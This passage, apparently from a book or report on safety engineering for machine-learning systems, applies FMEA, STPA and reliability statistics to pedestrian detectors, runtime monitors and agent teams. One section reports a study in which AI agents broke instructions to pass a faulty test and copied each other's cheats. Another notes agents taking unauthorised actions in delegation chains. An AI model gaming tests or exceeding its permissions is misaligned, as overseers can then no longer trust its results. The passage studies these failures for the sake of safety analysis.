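These limits are less of an obstacle for the detector than for the car. A detector that misses 1 pedestrian in 1,000 fails often enough for a team to measure. Measurement is harder for the whole car, which has to be far more reliable than any of its sensors. A company that builds the car first and then tries to prove its safety by driving would need a large fleet and many years, a problem Werling and colleagues call the "Approval Trap."

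They propose testing the components and calculating the result for the car. In their example, the car brakes if at least two of its three sensors detect the pedestrian. With miss rates of about 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3 per cent, two or more sensors miss the same person about once in 91,000 encounters. The company would need about 100,000 successful stops to reach that estimate by testing the whole car, compared with 1,000 encounters when testing the sensors. This reduction in testing depends on the sensors failing independently. *Self-Driving Car Safety Quantification via Component-Level Analysis* (Vaicenavicius, Wiklund and colleagues, 2021) also uses a braking example, and combines separate statistics for the perception system and for the conditions in which the car drives.

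Salako and Muhammad work on another approach, conservative Bayesian inference. An assessor states only the prior beliefs that the evidence can justify, such as 90 per cent confidence that a classifier meets its target. The method then finds the least favourable result consistent with those beliefs and the test data. This keeps hidden optimistic assumptions out of the calculation, but it doesn't make a small test more informative. Earlier studies using the method found cases in which road tests could not demonstrate the desired reliability. Researchers in this area have also proposed releasing self-driving cars in stages, so that each period of safe driving provides evidence for the next, larger release.

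### Turning rates into ratings

Once the team has a rate, it can look up the rating. In their medical example, Mercolli and colleagues use scales that a task group of American medical physicists drew up for radiotherapy. *PTCOG Treatment Efficiency Subcommittee Risk Assessment Report on Patient-Specific Quality Assurance* (2026), from a group of particle therapy specialists, uses the same scales and supplies the middle row here:

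| Rating | Occurrence: share of cases with the failure | Detection: share of failures that nobody notices |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | below 0.01% | below 0.01% |
| 4 | 0.1% | 1% |
| 10 | above 5% | above 20% |

The detector's overall miss rate of 0.119 per cent corresponds to a rating of about 4, but its miss rate of 2 per cent on rainy nights should be rated much higher.

The test of 3,000 images without a miss could justify almost any rating on this scale. A team would enter a 1 if it used the observed rate of zero, or a 4 if it used the upper bound and treated the images as independent. If it counted the 60 encounters instead, the upper bound would be 4.9 per cent and the rating would be just short of a 10. The upper bound is safer because a team must then test a failure mode thoroughly to give it a low rating. But it can also make a rare failure look common because nobody has tested for it,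 so the worksheet should show the observed rate as well.

This step is much easier for ordinary equipment. *Is a weekly qualitative picket fence test sufficient?* describes an FMEA of the movable metal leaves that shape the beam in radiotherapy machines. The hospital had results from 16,855 tests on 11 machines over seven years, so the team divided the number of failed tests by the total and looked up the matching occurrence rating in a table. The team had no such count for detection, so an expert rated the monthly test a 4, and the team improved that by two points for a weekly test.

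Ratings easily become inconsistent when nobody has measured how often the model fails. In their worksheet, Mercolli and colleagues rate the occurrence of each of the three causes of a faulty prediction at 3 or lower, but they rate the same faulty output at 6 where it reappears as a reason for doctors to misread an image. They chose the numbers only as an illustration and warn that such ratings are subjective, but a team that had measured the model's error rate would have noticed the difference.

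A scale from one field may also be wrong for another. On the radiotherapy scale, a failure is unlikely if it occurs in fewer than 0.01 per cent of cases. If a million cars each have to brake for a pedestrian once in ten years (an illustrative figure), a miss rate of 0.01 per cent means ten missed pedestrians a year. A car maker may not want to give its best rating to a failure that frequent.

### Whether anyone notices

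A zero check reveals some faults in the pressure sensor, but there is no equivalent check for a street scene. If the detector misses a pedestrian, its output looks the same as a correct output for an empty road. *TRIM* (2026), which presents a monitor for detectors that use laser scans, calls such failures "silent" because the software that plans the car's path gets no sign that anything is missing.

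The detector's own scores can provide a warning, but even calibrated scores may not reveal which markings are wrong. Scores are calibrated if they match the observed results, so that markings with a score of 0.9 are right 90 per cent of the time. Pan and colleagues point out that calibrated scores may not separate a model's right answers from its wrong ones. For example, a model that is right 90 per cent of the time and gives every answer a score of 0.9 is perfectly calibrated, but its scores can't help anyone find the wrong answers. Missed pedestrians are even harder to detect from scores, because the detector may produce no marking to score.

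Another common check, out-of-distribution detection, looks for inputs unlike the training data, on the assumption that the model is more likely to fail on them. Many methods flag an input when the model is uncertain about it, or when its internal representation is far from those of the training data. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* that neither uncertainty nor distance measures whether an input is out of distribution. A model can be uncertain about a familiar sight, such as a person half hidden by a parked car, and confident about an object it has never seen. Larger models and more data did not remove the problem.

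Even a perfect out-of-distribution check would leave many errors unnoticed, because a pedestrian detector can be wrong about an ordinary image and right about a strange one. A team that gives missed pedestrians a good detection rating because the car has such a check is rating the car's ability to recognize strange images rather than its ability to notice missed pedestrians.

Researchers have therefore built monitors meant to predict the errors themselves. TRIM tracks how the detector's internal activity changes over a sequence of scans. *Knowledge-Guided Failure Prediction* (2026) adds information from a separate, general-purpose image model, because the detector's internal activity can look normal even when it fails to detect a person.

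A monitor can make mistakes too, but the team can count them. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (2026) treats a monitor as a classifier that accepts or rejects each output and can raise false alarms or miss errors. For the detection column, the team needs the share of the detector's errors that the monitor accepts. If the detector misses 200 pedestrians in testing and the monitor raises an alarm for 150 of them, 25 per cent of the failures go unnoticed, which still rates a 10 on the radiotherapy scale.

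The team needs a large sample of errors to justify a better rating. The monitor would have to catch 300 independent errors in a row to support a claim that only 1 per cent escape. At an overall miss rate of 0.119 per cent, the detector would produce that many errors in about 250,000 encounters. The team can collect them faster by testing in difficult conditions, or by planting errors as researchers did for the physicists who reviewed radiotherapy plans. However, a monitor that catches planted errors may do worse with natural ones.

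False alarms limit how sensitive the monitor can be. Suppose it catches 80 per cent of the misses but also raises an alarm in 1 per cent of the encounters that the detector handled correctly (illustrative figures). In 100,000 encounters, it would catch 95 of the 119 misses and raise about 1,000 false alarms. Fewer than one alarm in ten would indicate a real miss. If the car braked at every alarm, the monitor would create a new hazard, and if it only warned the driver, the driver would soon learn to ignore the warnings.

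People have similar trouble with language models. Zhao cites research on three model families in which versions trained to follow instructions were right more often, but also declined fewer questions and gave more wrong answers that sounded plausible. People checking the answers overlooked some of the errors, especially on difficult questions. The occurrence rating can therefore improve from one model to the next while the detection rating gets worse, and a team that measures only accuracy will miss the change in detection.

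### Filling in the columns

The occurrence and detection columns for a model should each contain a rate, the condition in which the team measured it, an interval or upper bound, the date and the model version. The rating can stand beside them. These entries are illustrative:

| Row | Measured rate | 95% upper bound | Condition | Date and version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misses a pedestrian by day | 2 of 4,000 encounters (0.05%) | 0.16% | dry city streets, up to 50 km/h | March 2026, version 4.2 |
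| Misses a pedestrian on a rainy night | 6 of 300 encounters (2%) | 3.9% | lit city streets, up to 50 km/h | April 2026, version 4.2 |
| Monitor does not notice the miss | 20 of 200 misses (10%) | 14% | collected misses, day and night | April 2026, version 4.2 with monitor 1.3 |

The rate applies only under the condition listed with it. This table has no data to support a claim about unlit country roads, so they need their own row, marked "not measured" until somebody tests the model there. Readers could more easily mistake an empty cell or a guessed rating of 3 for evidence.

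The version should cover everything that affects the output. For the detector, that includes the camera settings and the score threshold. For a language model, Zhao lists the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions), the documents it can retrieve and the filters on its answers. If any of these change, the old rate applies to a different system, and the team has to justify reusing it.

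## Tracing effects when errors are shared

To fill in the effects column for the pedestrian detector, the team needs to know its miss rate and whether misses come singly or in runs. One missed image does no harm if the detector finds the person in the next, but a run of misses close to the car can kill somebody. A similar question arises when a car has two detectors, or when a company has one AI agent check another's work, because the second is only useful if it is right when the first is wrong.

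### One missed image and ten in a row

Suppose the car is travelling at 50 km/h, processes 20 images a second and needs about 12 metres to stop (illustrative figures). If a pedestrian is standing in the road 60 metres ahead, the car can continue for about 3.5 seconds, or 69 images, before it has to brake. If she steps out from behind a van 15 metres ahead, it has to brake within four images. Missing her in the first ten images has no effect in the first case but causes a collision in the second, so the two cases need separate rows.

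The worksheet lists a tracker that keeps people in memory for half a second, or ten images at this rate. Suppose the detector misses a pedestrian in 2 per cent of images. If the misses are independent, the chance of ten in a row is 0.02¹⁰, or about one in 100 million billion. If they are fully dependent, so that the detector misses a pedestrian in all ten images or in none, the chance is 2 per cent.

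Real detectors are somewhere in between. Suppose 1 per cent of pedestrians wear clothes that hide them from the detector completely, and the detector misses everyone else in 1 per cent of images. It still misses about 2 per cent of images overall, but it misses ten in a row for 1 per cent of pedestrians. A test that only counts missed images would give this detector the same score as one that misses the same share of images independently.

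Measurements suggest that long runs of misses are common. In *Modelling road hazards and the effect on AV safety of hazardous failures*, Popov, Buerkle and colleagues (2022) trained a standard detector for laser scans on public driving data and estimated that its misses lasted from a few frames to about 50. If misses were independent and the detector missed one frame in ten, the average run would last 1.1 frames.

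### From a crash back to single frames

A company may promise a maximum crash rate for its car while its engineers test what share of objects the detector finds. In *The missing link*, Salay, Czarnecki and colleagues (2021) set out an argument that connects the two figures. They start with misperception patterns, which describe errors over a stretch of driving. One example is "misses an object within 20 metres in at least 30 per cent of frames". A pattern is hazardous when it occurs in a scenario where it can cause a crash.

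They divide the total crash probability among these patterns and keep a remainder for situations that nobody listed. The probability for each pattern is the product of three terms:

P(scenario) × P(pattern, given the scenario) × P(crash, given both)

The detector mainly affects the middle term. Salay and colleagues split this term by conditions that make objects harder to see, such as poor light, and calculate it from the error rate per frame in each condition. They also need evidence that no crash can happen in the scenario without the pattern, and they suggest FMEA as one way to get it.

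In their case study, a car travelling at 40 km/h approaches a stopped vehicle, and its detector processes ten laser scans a second. Physical calculations and simulation showed that interrupting the braking for 0.48 seconds, or five frames, could cause a collision in the worst case. The tracker loses a vehicle only after nine missed frames in a row, so the detector has to miss the vehicle in at least 14 frames to cause a collision. The longest approach lasts 55 frames.

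| Scene | Frames tested | Observed misses | Upper bound per frame | Resulting bound on 14 or more misses in 55 frames |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 1,479 | 5.2% | 6.7% | 0.001% |
| Crowded | 67 | 4.5% | 11.0% | 0.2% |

The bound on the pattern, weighted by how often each kind of scene occurs, is about 1 in 10,000 approaches. Crowded scenes contribute almost nine-tenths of this bound, although they make up less than 5 per cent of scenes and the detector did slightly better in them. Their bound is high because the test included few of them. At the observed rate of 4.5 per cent, the same formula gives about 1 in 10 million. Testing more crowded scenes could therefore lower the bound more than improving the detector would.

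Salay and colleagues assume that intersections are 500 metres apart, that the car meets a stopped vehicle at each one, and that every occurrence of the pattern ends in a crash. On those assumptions, the bound is about one crash every 5,000 kilometres. The figure is a deliberately pessimistic limit for a single scenario, not a forecast.

However, the formula optimistically treats the misses as independent, which Salay and colleagues consider appropriate for typical cars but not for unusual ones. If a detector misses an oddly shaped vehicle once, it will probably keep missing it. If, for illustration, one stopped vehicle in 1,000 is of a kind the detector never recognises, the pattern occurs in at least 1 in 1,000 approaches, ten times the calculated bound.

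They propose different formulas for different conditions. Rain may disturb each frame separately, while a reflective surface on the other car disturbs every frame. The team can't tell from unrelated test images which formula applies, so it also needs recordings of complete approaches.

### Error sequences in MoSAFE

*STEAM & MoSAFE* (Czarnecki and Kuwajima, 2023) extends this reasoning to other components and to the severity of a crash. In the MoSAFE method, the analyst starts with dangerous behaviour by the whole car, such as an interruption in braking. The analyst then works backward through the software, asking at each component which sequence of input errors could produce that behaviour.

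If the tracker loses the vehicle ahead, the planning software stops braking, so braking is interrupted for as long as the tracker's errors last. The tracker fills in short gaps, so the detector may have to miss the vehicle for more frames than the interruption lasts. Engineers can't trace the errors back beyond the detector, because nobody can read a neural network's logic as they can read the tracker's. They instead test how often the detector produces the dangerous sequence of errors.

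In the main example, a car is travelling at 54 km/h towards a stationary vehicle. The length of the interruption limits how severe the crash can be:

| Total interruption in braking | Highest possible impact speed | Severity class |
|---|---|---|
| under 1.97 seconds | no collision | none |
| 1.97 to 2.29 seconds | 19 km/h | S0 (mildest) |
| 2.29 to 2.76 seconds | 28 km/h | S1 |
| 2.76 to 3.57 seconds | 37 km/h | S2 |
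| over 3.57 seconds | 54 km/h | S3 (most severe) |

A single severity rating for "misses a vehicle" would hide these differences. The timing of the interruptions matters too. Two interruptions totaling four seconds led to an impact at about 22 km/h, as did a single interruption of 2.39 seconds at the worst moment. Czarnecki and Kuwajima state that one continuous interruption can always do at least as much damage as several with the same total length. Engineers therefore don't have to simulate every possible combination of misses.

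The method was tested on real driving software in a detailed simulator, with 100 runs for each number of consecutive missed frames. Collisions occurred in none of the runs with 23 missed frames, 17 per cent of those with 24, and all of those with 27. The method had predicted that up to 16 would be safe. It was too cautious mainly because it assumed that the car would accelerate as hard as possible whenever it was not braking.

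The resulting requirement, which a test team can use, is to limit the probability of 24 or more misses within 56 consecutive frames. But the method needs ordinary software between the detector and the brakes. In a car whose software is mainly neural networks, people often can't interpret the signals between the parts, so engineers can't tell which signals are wrong.

### Two detectors with the same weak spots

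Adding a second detector helps less if it tends to miss the same pedestrians as the first. If each detector misses 1 per cent of pedestrians and their misses are independent, both miss the same person in 0.01 per cent of encounters. If the second detector also misses half of the pedestrians the first one misses, that figure rises to 0.5 per cent, which is 50 times as high.

Engineers call this common-cause failure when the shared misses have one shared reason. A simple way to calculate its effect, the beta-factor model, divides each component's failures into a share that affects all the components at once and a remainder that is independent:

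| Share of misses with a common cause | Encounters in which both detectors miss | Compared with independent misses |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.01% | 1 time |
| 1% | 0.02% | 2 times |
| 10% | 0.11% | 11 times |
| 50% | 0.50% | 50 times |
| 100% | 1.00% | 100 times |

If a common cause accounts for 1 per cent of the misses, the joint miss rate doubles. Above that level, most joint misses come from the common cause, and reducing the detectors' other errors hardly helps. The same problem affects the earlier estimate that a car with three sensors would miss one pedestrian in 91,000. If all three sensors shared a tenth of the best sensor's misses, the car would miss about one in 9,000.

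Detectors can fail together even if their developers share no code or data, simply because some conditions are hard for both. Suppose both detectors have the miss rates from the earlier example, 0.1 per cent normally and 2 per cent on rainy nights, which average 0.29 per cent if a tenth of encounters happen on rainy nights. Multiplying the averages gives a joint rate of 0.00084 per cent. But if the misses are independent within each condition, the joint rate is

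0.9 × 0.1% × 0.1% + 0.1 × 2% × 2% = 0.0041%

This is almost five times higher, because both detectors have their worst results on the same nights.

### Separately written programs

Software engineers faced this problem long before machine learning. In N-version programming, several teams write the same program separately, and the computer uses the answer that most versions give. The idea is that different programmers will make different mistakes.

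Knight and Leveson tested whether separately written versions of a program fail independently in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986). Programmers at two universities wrote 27 versions from one specification, and each version went through a million automated tests, according to the embedded-software writer Ganssle. Many versions failed on the same inputs, so Knight and Leveson rejected the assumption of independent errors for this problem. Brilliant, Knight and Leveson later reported in *Analysis of faults in an N-version software experiment* (1990) that the individual versions were extremely reliable. High reliability and separate authors were therefore not enough to make the failures independent.

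Some supporters of N-version programming criticised the experiment. *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* stressed that the experiment had examined only one aspect of the method, the statistical independence of failures. Voting among versions can still prevent failures when the errors differ, but an engineer can't calculate the benefit by multiplying the versions' failure rates.

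In *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, Butler and Finelli argue that when a system's failure rate must be extremely low, experiments cannot justify assuming that failures are independent, and the subjective arguments for independence are too weak to justify it either.

### Language models that fail together

Cost used to limit N-version programming, since writing three versions cost about three times as much as writing one. Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) notes that language models have made programs much cheaper to write, and that people have begun experimenting with many versions again. Companies can also have several models vote on an answer, or have one agent review another's work.

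The models may share many errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) analysed benchmark results for 349 models in one collection and 71 in another. In the smaller collection, a model from Google and a model from the company Writer were both wrong on about 22 per cent of the questions. They gave the same wrong answer on 99.87 per cent of those questions, although the researchers knew of no publicly stated link between the two. If both models take part in a vote, their shared mistake is counted twice.

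More accurate models also had more strongly correlated errors. Replacing two models with better ones should reduce the number of mistakes, but a larger share of the remaining mistakes may be shared by both, so the team would have to measure the shared errors again after the upgrade.

*Agent Behavioral Contracts II* (Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj, 2026) reports a test of what happens when agents use the same model. The researchers ran 18,000 tasks in which one agent handed its work to a second, and scored the results with fixed rules. When both agents ran on the same Mistral model, both failed on 90 per cent of the tasks on which at least one failed. If the two fail equally often, the second agent fails about 95 per cent of the time when the first does, so as a back-up it would prevent only about one failure in 20.

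Some of those joint failures may have happened because the second agent received the first one's work. But using a different model for the second agent significantly weakened the link between their failures, which suggests that sharing a model was part of the cause. Using a model from a different company made no further significant difference.

Different kinds of model can also fail together. Bhardwaj and colleagues cite an experiment by McDonnell and colleagues in which three conventional machine-learning models of different types made joint errors 3.5 times as often as they would if their errors were independent. Because the models agreed with each other in 57 per cent of the errors, a system that sent cases for human review only when they disagreed would have missed more than half of its errors.

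Shared failures do less harm in a chain where every agent has to succeed. If four agents each succeed on 75 per cent of tasks and their failures are independent, the chain succeeds on 32 per cent of tasks. If they all fail on the same tasks, it succeeds on 75 per cent, and if no two ever fail on the same task, it never succeeds. Individual success rates are therefore very little help in predicting the chain's success rate. Bhardwaj and colleagues narrow the range of possible rates by measuring how often combinations of agents succeed together. For one four-stage system, using 14 such measurements instead of 10 raised the success rate they could guarantee from 25 to 41 per cent.

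Errors can also overlap less than expected. In *More Agents, More Reliable?*, three models read official web pages and listed the hazards of chemical substances. For substances with several hazard statements, the results were:

| System | Failures | Runs |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 0 | 70 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 7 | 69 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 30 | 70 |
| Majority vote of the three | 1 | 70 |

If the two weaker models had failed independently, they should have failed together and outvoted the best model in about three runs. The vote failed only once, possibly because the two models had trouble with different substances. This is weak evidence, since the group had only seven substances and all of Gemini's failures involved the same one.

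The vote protected the system from its weakest model but did not clearly beat its best one. The software that combines the answers can also fail. If it fails on 5 per cent of requests, the whole system fails at least that often, however many models vote. At that rate, the vote would lose most of its advantage over Gemini alone.

### Errors that spread

Agents may also pick up errors from each other. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, gave AI agents programming problems with one faulty test. An honest agent could submit correct code that failed the test, or report the fault. A cheating agent broke the instructions by writing code to pass the faulty test.

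Only 7 per cent of agents cheated when they worked alone. In teams that kept a shared record of each member's submissions, 33 per cent cheated in the first round, when the record was still empty and they couldn't have copied each other. Vaid traced the increase to one sentence in the team instructions, which said that code passing the visible tests is accepted, so this was a common-cause failure. When lone agents received the same sentence, 30 of 68 cheated.

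In later rounds, the record listed the code that each teammate had submitted in the previous round and labelled it as accepted if it had passed the tests. An agent that opened the record could find a cheat marked as accepted and copy it, which could make the problem worse.

An FMEA of such a team should include a row for the misleading instruction and should list "other agents copy it" as a possible effect of a single cheat. An analyst following the usual rule of analysing one failure at a time would miss this copying unless they traced the first agent's output to everyone who reads it.

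Permissions can also get lost as agents pass on work. Pan and colleagues cite experiments by Xu and colleagues in which longer chains of delegation led to more unauthorised actions in some hierarchies, even when the agents completed more of their tasks. They recommend checking every important action against the original authorisation, since a summary may have changed on its way down the chain.

Engineers can account for errors that spread between modules when they estimate failure rates. Pan and colleagues describe a study that injected errors into a simulated car's object detection and positioning software. In the study's model, each module had one rate for its own errors and another for errors triggered by other modules. This model fitted the results better than models that treated the modules as independent.

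### Looking for common causes

Reliability engineers already use common-cause analysis to look for anything that redundant parts share, such as a power supply, a ground contact or, on Ariane 5, identical software. The same search works for learned components, though the list of things they can share is longer. These examples are illustrative:

| Shared by | What they share | Joint failure | Possible action |
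|---|---|---|---|
| two camera detectors | training images with few wheelchairs | both miss wheelchair users | add such images and test both detectors on them |
| camera and radar | a blocked line of sight | neither finds a child behind a van | slow down beside parked vans |
| writing and reviewing agents | the same language model | the reviewer accepts the writer's mistake | use a different model or a fixed rule |
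| a team of agents | a misleading instruction | many agents cheat | correct the instruction |

Using different technology helps against only some causes of shared errors. Radar works in the dark, where a camera struggles, but a van may hide a child from both.

The team can measure how much the two detectors' errors overlap by testing the second detector on encounters that the first one missed. If the first misses 1 per cent of pedestrians, and the second misses 60 out of a sample of 200 that the first missed, both miss about 0.3 per cent of all pedestrians. The 200 encounters should come from normal use, and the figure needs confidence bounds like any other measured rate.

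### Errors that cause no accident

A detector doesn't have to be as reliable as the whole car, because many of its errors happen when nothing is in danger. Popov and colleagues, from City, University of London and Intel, built a model to estimate how much this helps. In their model, a car on a motorway moves between normal and hazardous conditions and may overlook a hazard, notice it late or notice it at once. They took the timing of hazards from recordings of traffic on German motorways, where hazards began about 18 seconds after the previous one ended and lasted about four seconds.

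If the car overlooks one hazard in 10,000, it overlooks one about every 60 hours. But under the model, its chance of a serious accident in 9,100 hours of driving is only about 2 per cent, which corresponds to one accident in roughly 450,000 hours. If the car overlooks five hazards in 10,000, the chance rises to about 8 per cent.

Popov and colleagues had no data on how often an overlooked hazard leads to a crash, so they assumed values of around 1 in 10,000. The large gap between overlooked hazards and accidents depends on this assumption. If the true figure were ten times higher, there would be about ten times as many accidents. The traffic recordings can't be used to estimate the true figure, because they show how often hazards arise, not what a car that overlooked them would do.

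In the model, how long the car overlooked a hazard also had almost no effect on safety, because Popov and colleagues gave every overlooked hazard the same chance of ending in an accident, whether it went unnoticed for one second or three. This assumption explains why their result differs from that of MoSAFE, where a few extra missed frames turned a safe stop into a certain collision. Their result is therefore no reason to ignore long runs of misses.

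Some components have to meet much stricter limits. If the car responds wrongly to one in a million of the hazards it notices, and each wrong response causes an accident, the chance of an accident within 9,100 hours rises to about 80 per cent. The car meets more than a million hazards in that time, so it will probably make at least one such mistake.

Calm traffic also gives less protection when the same condition causes both the detector's error and the danger on the road. Rain, for example, can hide a pedestrian from the camera and make the car take longer to stop. Multiplying the detector's average miss rate by the average share of dangerous situations would then underestimate how often misses occur in dangerous situations. The team should measure the miss rate in dangerous situations, including on wet roads with people close to the car.

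## Finding hazards in which no component fails

A team can measure the error rate of every part of a system and still overlook an accident in which each part works as specified. This can happen with the maintenance assistant described by Pan and colleagues, which presents a superseded procedure to a technician as current.

Suppose the assistant serves garages that repair the car with emergency braking (the details are illustrative). The car's maker has switched to a new brake-pressure sensor and added a step to the replacement procedure: after fitting the sensor, the technician must load a calibration factor into the controller. A technician asks the assistant how to replace the sensor, gets the old procedure and follows it exactly. Without the factor, the readings are correct at zero but too high under pressure. The car passes its zero check, and in the next emergency the controller cuts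 the pump too early.

### What an FMEA of each part records

| Part | Function on the worksheet | Failure modes listed | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Document store | keeps every approved procedure | loses or corrupts a file | kept both versions, as the company's rules require |
| Search tool | finds the procedure that best matches the question | finds nothing, finds an unrelated procedure, responds late | found the old version, which matched the technician's wording better |
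| Language model | answers from the text it receives | invents a step, leaves one out | repeated every step and called the procedure current, as its cover page did |
| Technician | follows the instructions | skips or misreads a step | followed every step |

This worksheet is useful because a language model that leaves out the calibration step could cause the same collision, and the row for that failure would lead engineers to test for it. But nothing in the last column matches a listed failure mode. The technician needs the current procedure, and nobody made any part responsible for supplying it. The document store's designers could assume that the search tool filters out old versions, while the search tool's designers could assume that the store holds only current ones.

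Anyone who already knows about the problem can easily add "now in force" to the description of the search tool's function, so the methods differ mainly in how likely they are to make someone think of the problem beforehand.

### Ten what-if questions

A what-if team for the assistant might include a technician, a garage supervisor, a software engineer and somebody from the office that publishes the procedures. They could work through six prompts in the same way as the team for the bleach tank. These answers are illustrative:

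| Prompt | What if... | Consequence | Existing safeguard | Recommendation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inputs | the search finds two versions of a procedure? | the assistant may use the old one | none | search only procedures in force |
| Inputs | the technician does not say which sensor the car has? | the steps may be for another sensor | none | ask for the part number first |
| Timing | the office withdraws a procedure at noon? | the assistant uses it until the search index updates at night | nightly update | remove it from the index at once |
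| Timing | a procedure changes halfway through a job? | the technician mixes two versions | none | alert anyone with that job open |
| People | technicians stop checking the manual because the assistant is usually right? | nobody notices an old procedure | link to the source | show the version and date beside the steps |
| People | a technician notices a wrong step and quietly corrects it? | other garages repeat the mistake | telephone helpline | add a button for reporting errors |
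| Updates | the supplier replaces the language model? | the new model may shorten the safety warnings | none | repeat a fixed set of tests before switching |
| Misuse | a technician asks for a quicker way? | the assistant may suggest skipping the calibration | an instruction to the model | mark steps that nobody may skip |
| Misuse | somebody uses the assistant for another make of car? | the steps may not fit | warning on the start page | refuse unknown part numbers |
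| Scale | every garage gets the same wrong answer? | thousands of cars brake too weakly | none | record the version used on each car |

The questions about two versions and about a withdrawal at noon lead directly to the accident. The office knows when it withdraws procedures, and the software engineer knows when the index updates, but neither could see the delay between the two events alone. The question about scale affects how seriously the team takes the problem, because a technician with an old printout might repair a few cars incorrectly, while the assistant could give the same instructions in every garage.

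A team can draw more what-if questions from published failures. *Why Agentic Workflows Fail* (2026) draws on 397 failure records from the literature and 1,196 from the software platform GitHub. Pan and colleagues name several changes that can undermine a capable model, including an updated document collection, a delayed monitor and permissions that are too broad. The team can ask what would happen if each change occurred in its own system.

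Like the bleach tank's list, this one is incomplete. It has no question about two technicians sharing a job, for example.

The answers also contain no rates, so the team knows that the assistant can return an old procedure but has to run tests to find out how often. Most of the test questions should concern revised procedures, because a random sample of questions might include few about them.

### The central step of STPA

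An analyst using STPA starts with the loss, here an injured pedestrian, and the hazard, a car that leaves the garage with a wrongly calibrated sensor. The analyst then draws a diagram of who or what controls what. The office controls which procedures are in force, the assistant instructs the technician, and the supervisor decides when the car can leave. Feedback, such as a brake test result, goes in the other direction.

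For each control action, the analyst then looks for circumstances in which it would be unsafe in one of four ways:

| Control action | Not given | Given when unsafe | Too early or too late | Stopped too soon or continued too long |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The office withdraws a procedure | the old version stays in use | no replacement exists yet | garages receive the new sensor first | does not apply |
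| The assistant gives a procedure | the technician works from memory | the procedure is superseded or for another sensor | the technician has already fitted the sensor | the answer ends before the calibration step |
| The supervisor releases the car | no hazard | nobody has loaded the calibration factor | the brake test is unfinished | does not apply |

The analyst also has to explain how each unsafe action could happen. The assistant might give a superseded procedure because the office records withdrawals in a register that isn't connected to the search index. The office might not notice because it gets no report of which versions technicians use. These explanations lead to a testable requirement that the assistant check each procedure against the register and show nothing if the check fails.

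The table overlaps with the what-if session. The cell about a superseded procedure corresponds to the question about two versions, and the delayed withdrawal appears in both. In the what-if session, somebody had to think of each question, whereas STPA requires an entry in every cell, even if it is only "no hazard", so a reviewer can see what the analyst considered.

But the table is only as complete as the diagram. If the analyst leaves out the sensor's supplier, who could change the sensor again without telling the office, the table will have no cell for that change. The replacement of the language model has no obvious cell either, though a careful analyst might find it when looking for causes. Like the what-if session, STPA gives no rates.

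### What practitioners expected of FMEA and STPA

For *From plane crashes to algorithmic harm* (Rismani, Shelby and colleagues, 2022), the lead author interviewed 30 people at six companies who worked on the social and ethical risks of machine learning. Eleven were researchers, nine analysts or advisers, eight managers and two engineers. The interviewer spent about five minutes explaining each method, with a car tyre as the example for FMEA and a new surgical technique for STPA, and about ten minutes discussing it.

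| Method | What participants thought it would do | What they thought it would not do, or would do poorly |
|---|---|---|
| FMEA | put their existing brainstorming in order; connect failures with causes and controls | examine how people interact with the system; divide a large model into functions; find every failure mode |
| STPA | start from the people who could lose something; show how a model fits into a larger decision | represent complicated social relationships as control and feedback; fit easily into their companies |

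Many participants were already somewhat familiar with processes like FMEA but found parts of STPA foreign, so they expected STPA to need more training. A program manager thought it would also need more cooperation between teams. Participants wanted evidence that STPA worked before making that effort. One product manager said both methods were far from the company's engineering culture and that companies might need to hire a new type of person to use them.

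Participants also doubted that either method would work for a model with no defined use or with many uses. An analyst can't fill in the effects column without knowing what somebody will do with a wrong answer. Likelihood was also hard to estimate. One researcher said that a concern could be serious even when nobody knew whether it was 10 or 90 per cent likely.

Rismani and colleagues add that neither method can determine whether a product should exist. An FMEA of software that classifies people's gender might make the software slightly safer, but would not address the objection that nobody should automate the task.

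These were first impressions from people without expertise in safety engineering, most of them at large multinational companies. The interviews left too little time to discuss the last step of STPA properly. They are therefore better evidence about what would make companies reluctant to adopt the methods than about what the methods can find.

### Trials on AI products

The following year, members of the same group tried both methods themselves. Rismani, Shelby and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond the ML Model*, analysed the development and use of software that generates images from text. They gathered information from eight people who developed, evaluated or managed such products and from workshops with 15 artists. The lead author then did an FMEA and an STPA of three stages:

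| Stage | Failure modes from FMEA | Unsafe control actions from STPA |
|---|---|---|
| Preparing the training data | 22 | 22 |
| Combining the image model with safety filters | 14 | 16 |
| Using the product to plan a film | 11 | 9 |
| Total | 47 | 47 |

Each of the six analyses took 10 to 12 hours. Both methods showed that a filter meant to remove non-English text could also remove new English words or words used mainly by particular social groups, so the product might work less well for artists from those groups. Finding this problem did not require knowing how the image model worked.

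STPA also revealed problems between teams. The team responsible for ethical requirements could send them too late for the product team to build the filters. The product team also did not see the results from the filter that checked finished images, so it could not use them to adjust the model.

One person did both analyses from the same information, and the lists were not meant to be exhaustive, so the equal totals do not show that the methods are equally good. The problem of late requirements is more informative. STPA found it because its diagram included the teams, while the FMEA of the same stage started from six operations such as "filter for non-English data". If those operations had included "send the requirements", applying the guide word "late" would have identified the same problem. At least part of STPA's advantage therefore came from its wider boundary.

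In *From Silos to Systems*, Rismani, Dobbe and Moon (2024) again applied STPA to text-to-image software, and also to two medical projects. One was a Dutch project to warn doctors of sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, in premature babies. The other was a Canadian project for a pump that learns how much insulin each patient needs.

The sepsis alert resembles the garage case. An audit could find its accuracy and fairness acceptable, but a doctor who trusts it too much or misunderstands it could still misdiagnose a baby. The same software may also need a different control diagram depending on the hospital's rules. If doctors may ignore the alert, it gives them information, but if they must act on it, it partly controls the treatment.

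Rismani and colleagues adapted STPA in a guideline called PHASE. They added losses such as the loss of privacy or creativity. They also added causes that arise when retraining or wider use changes a model's behavior faster than people update the safeguards. The results still depend on the analyst's choices. An analyst who leaves the doctor out of the diagram will miss the misdiagnosis, so Rismani and colleagues suggest that several analysts work on the same system and compare their lists.

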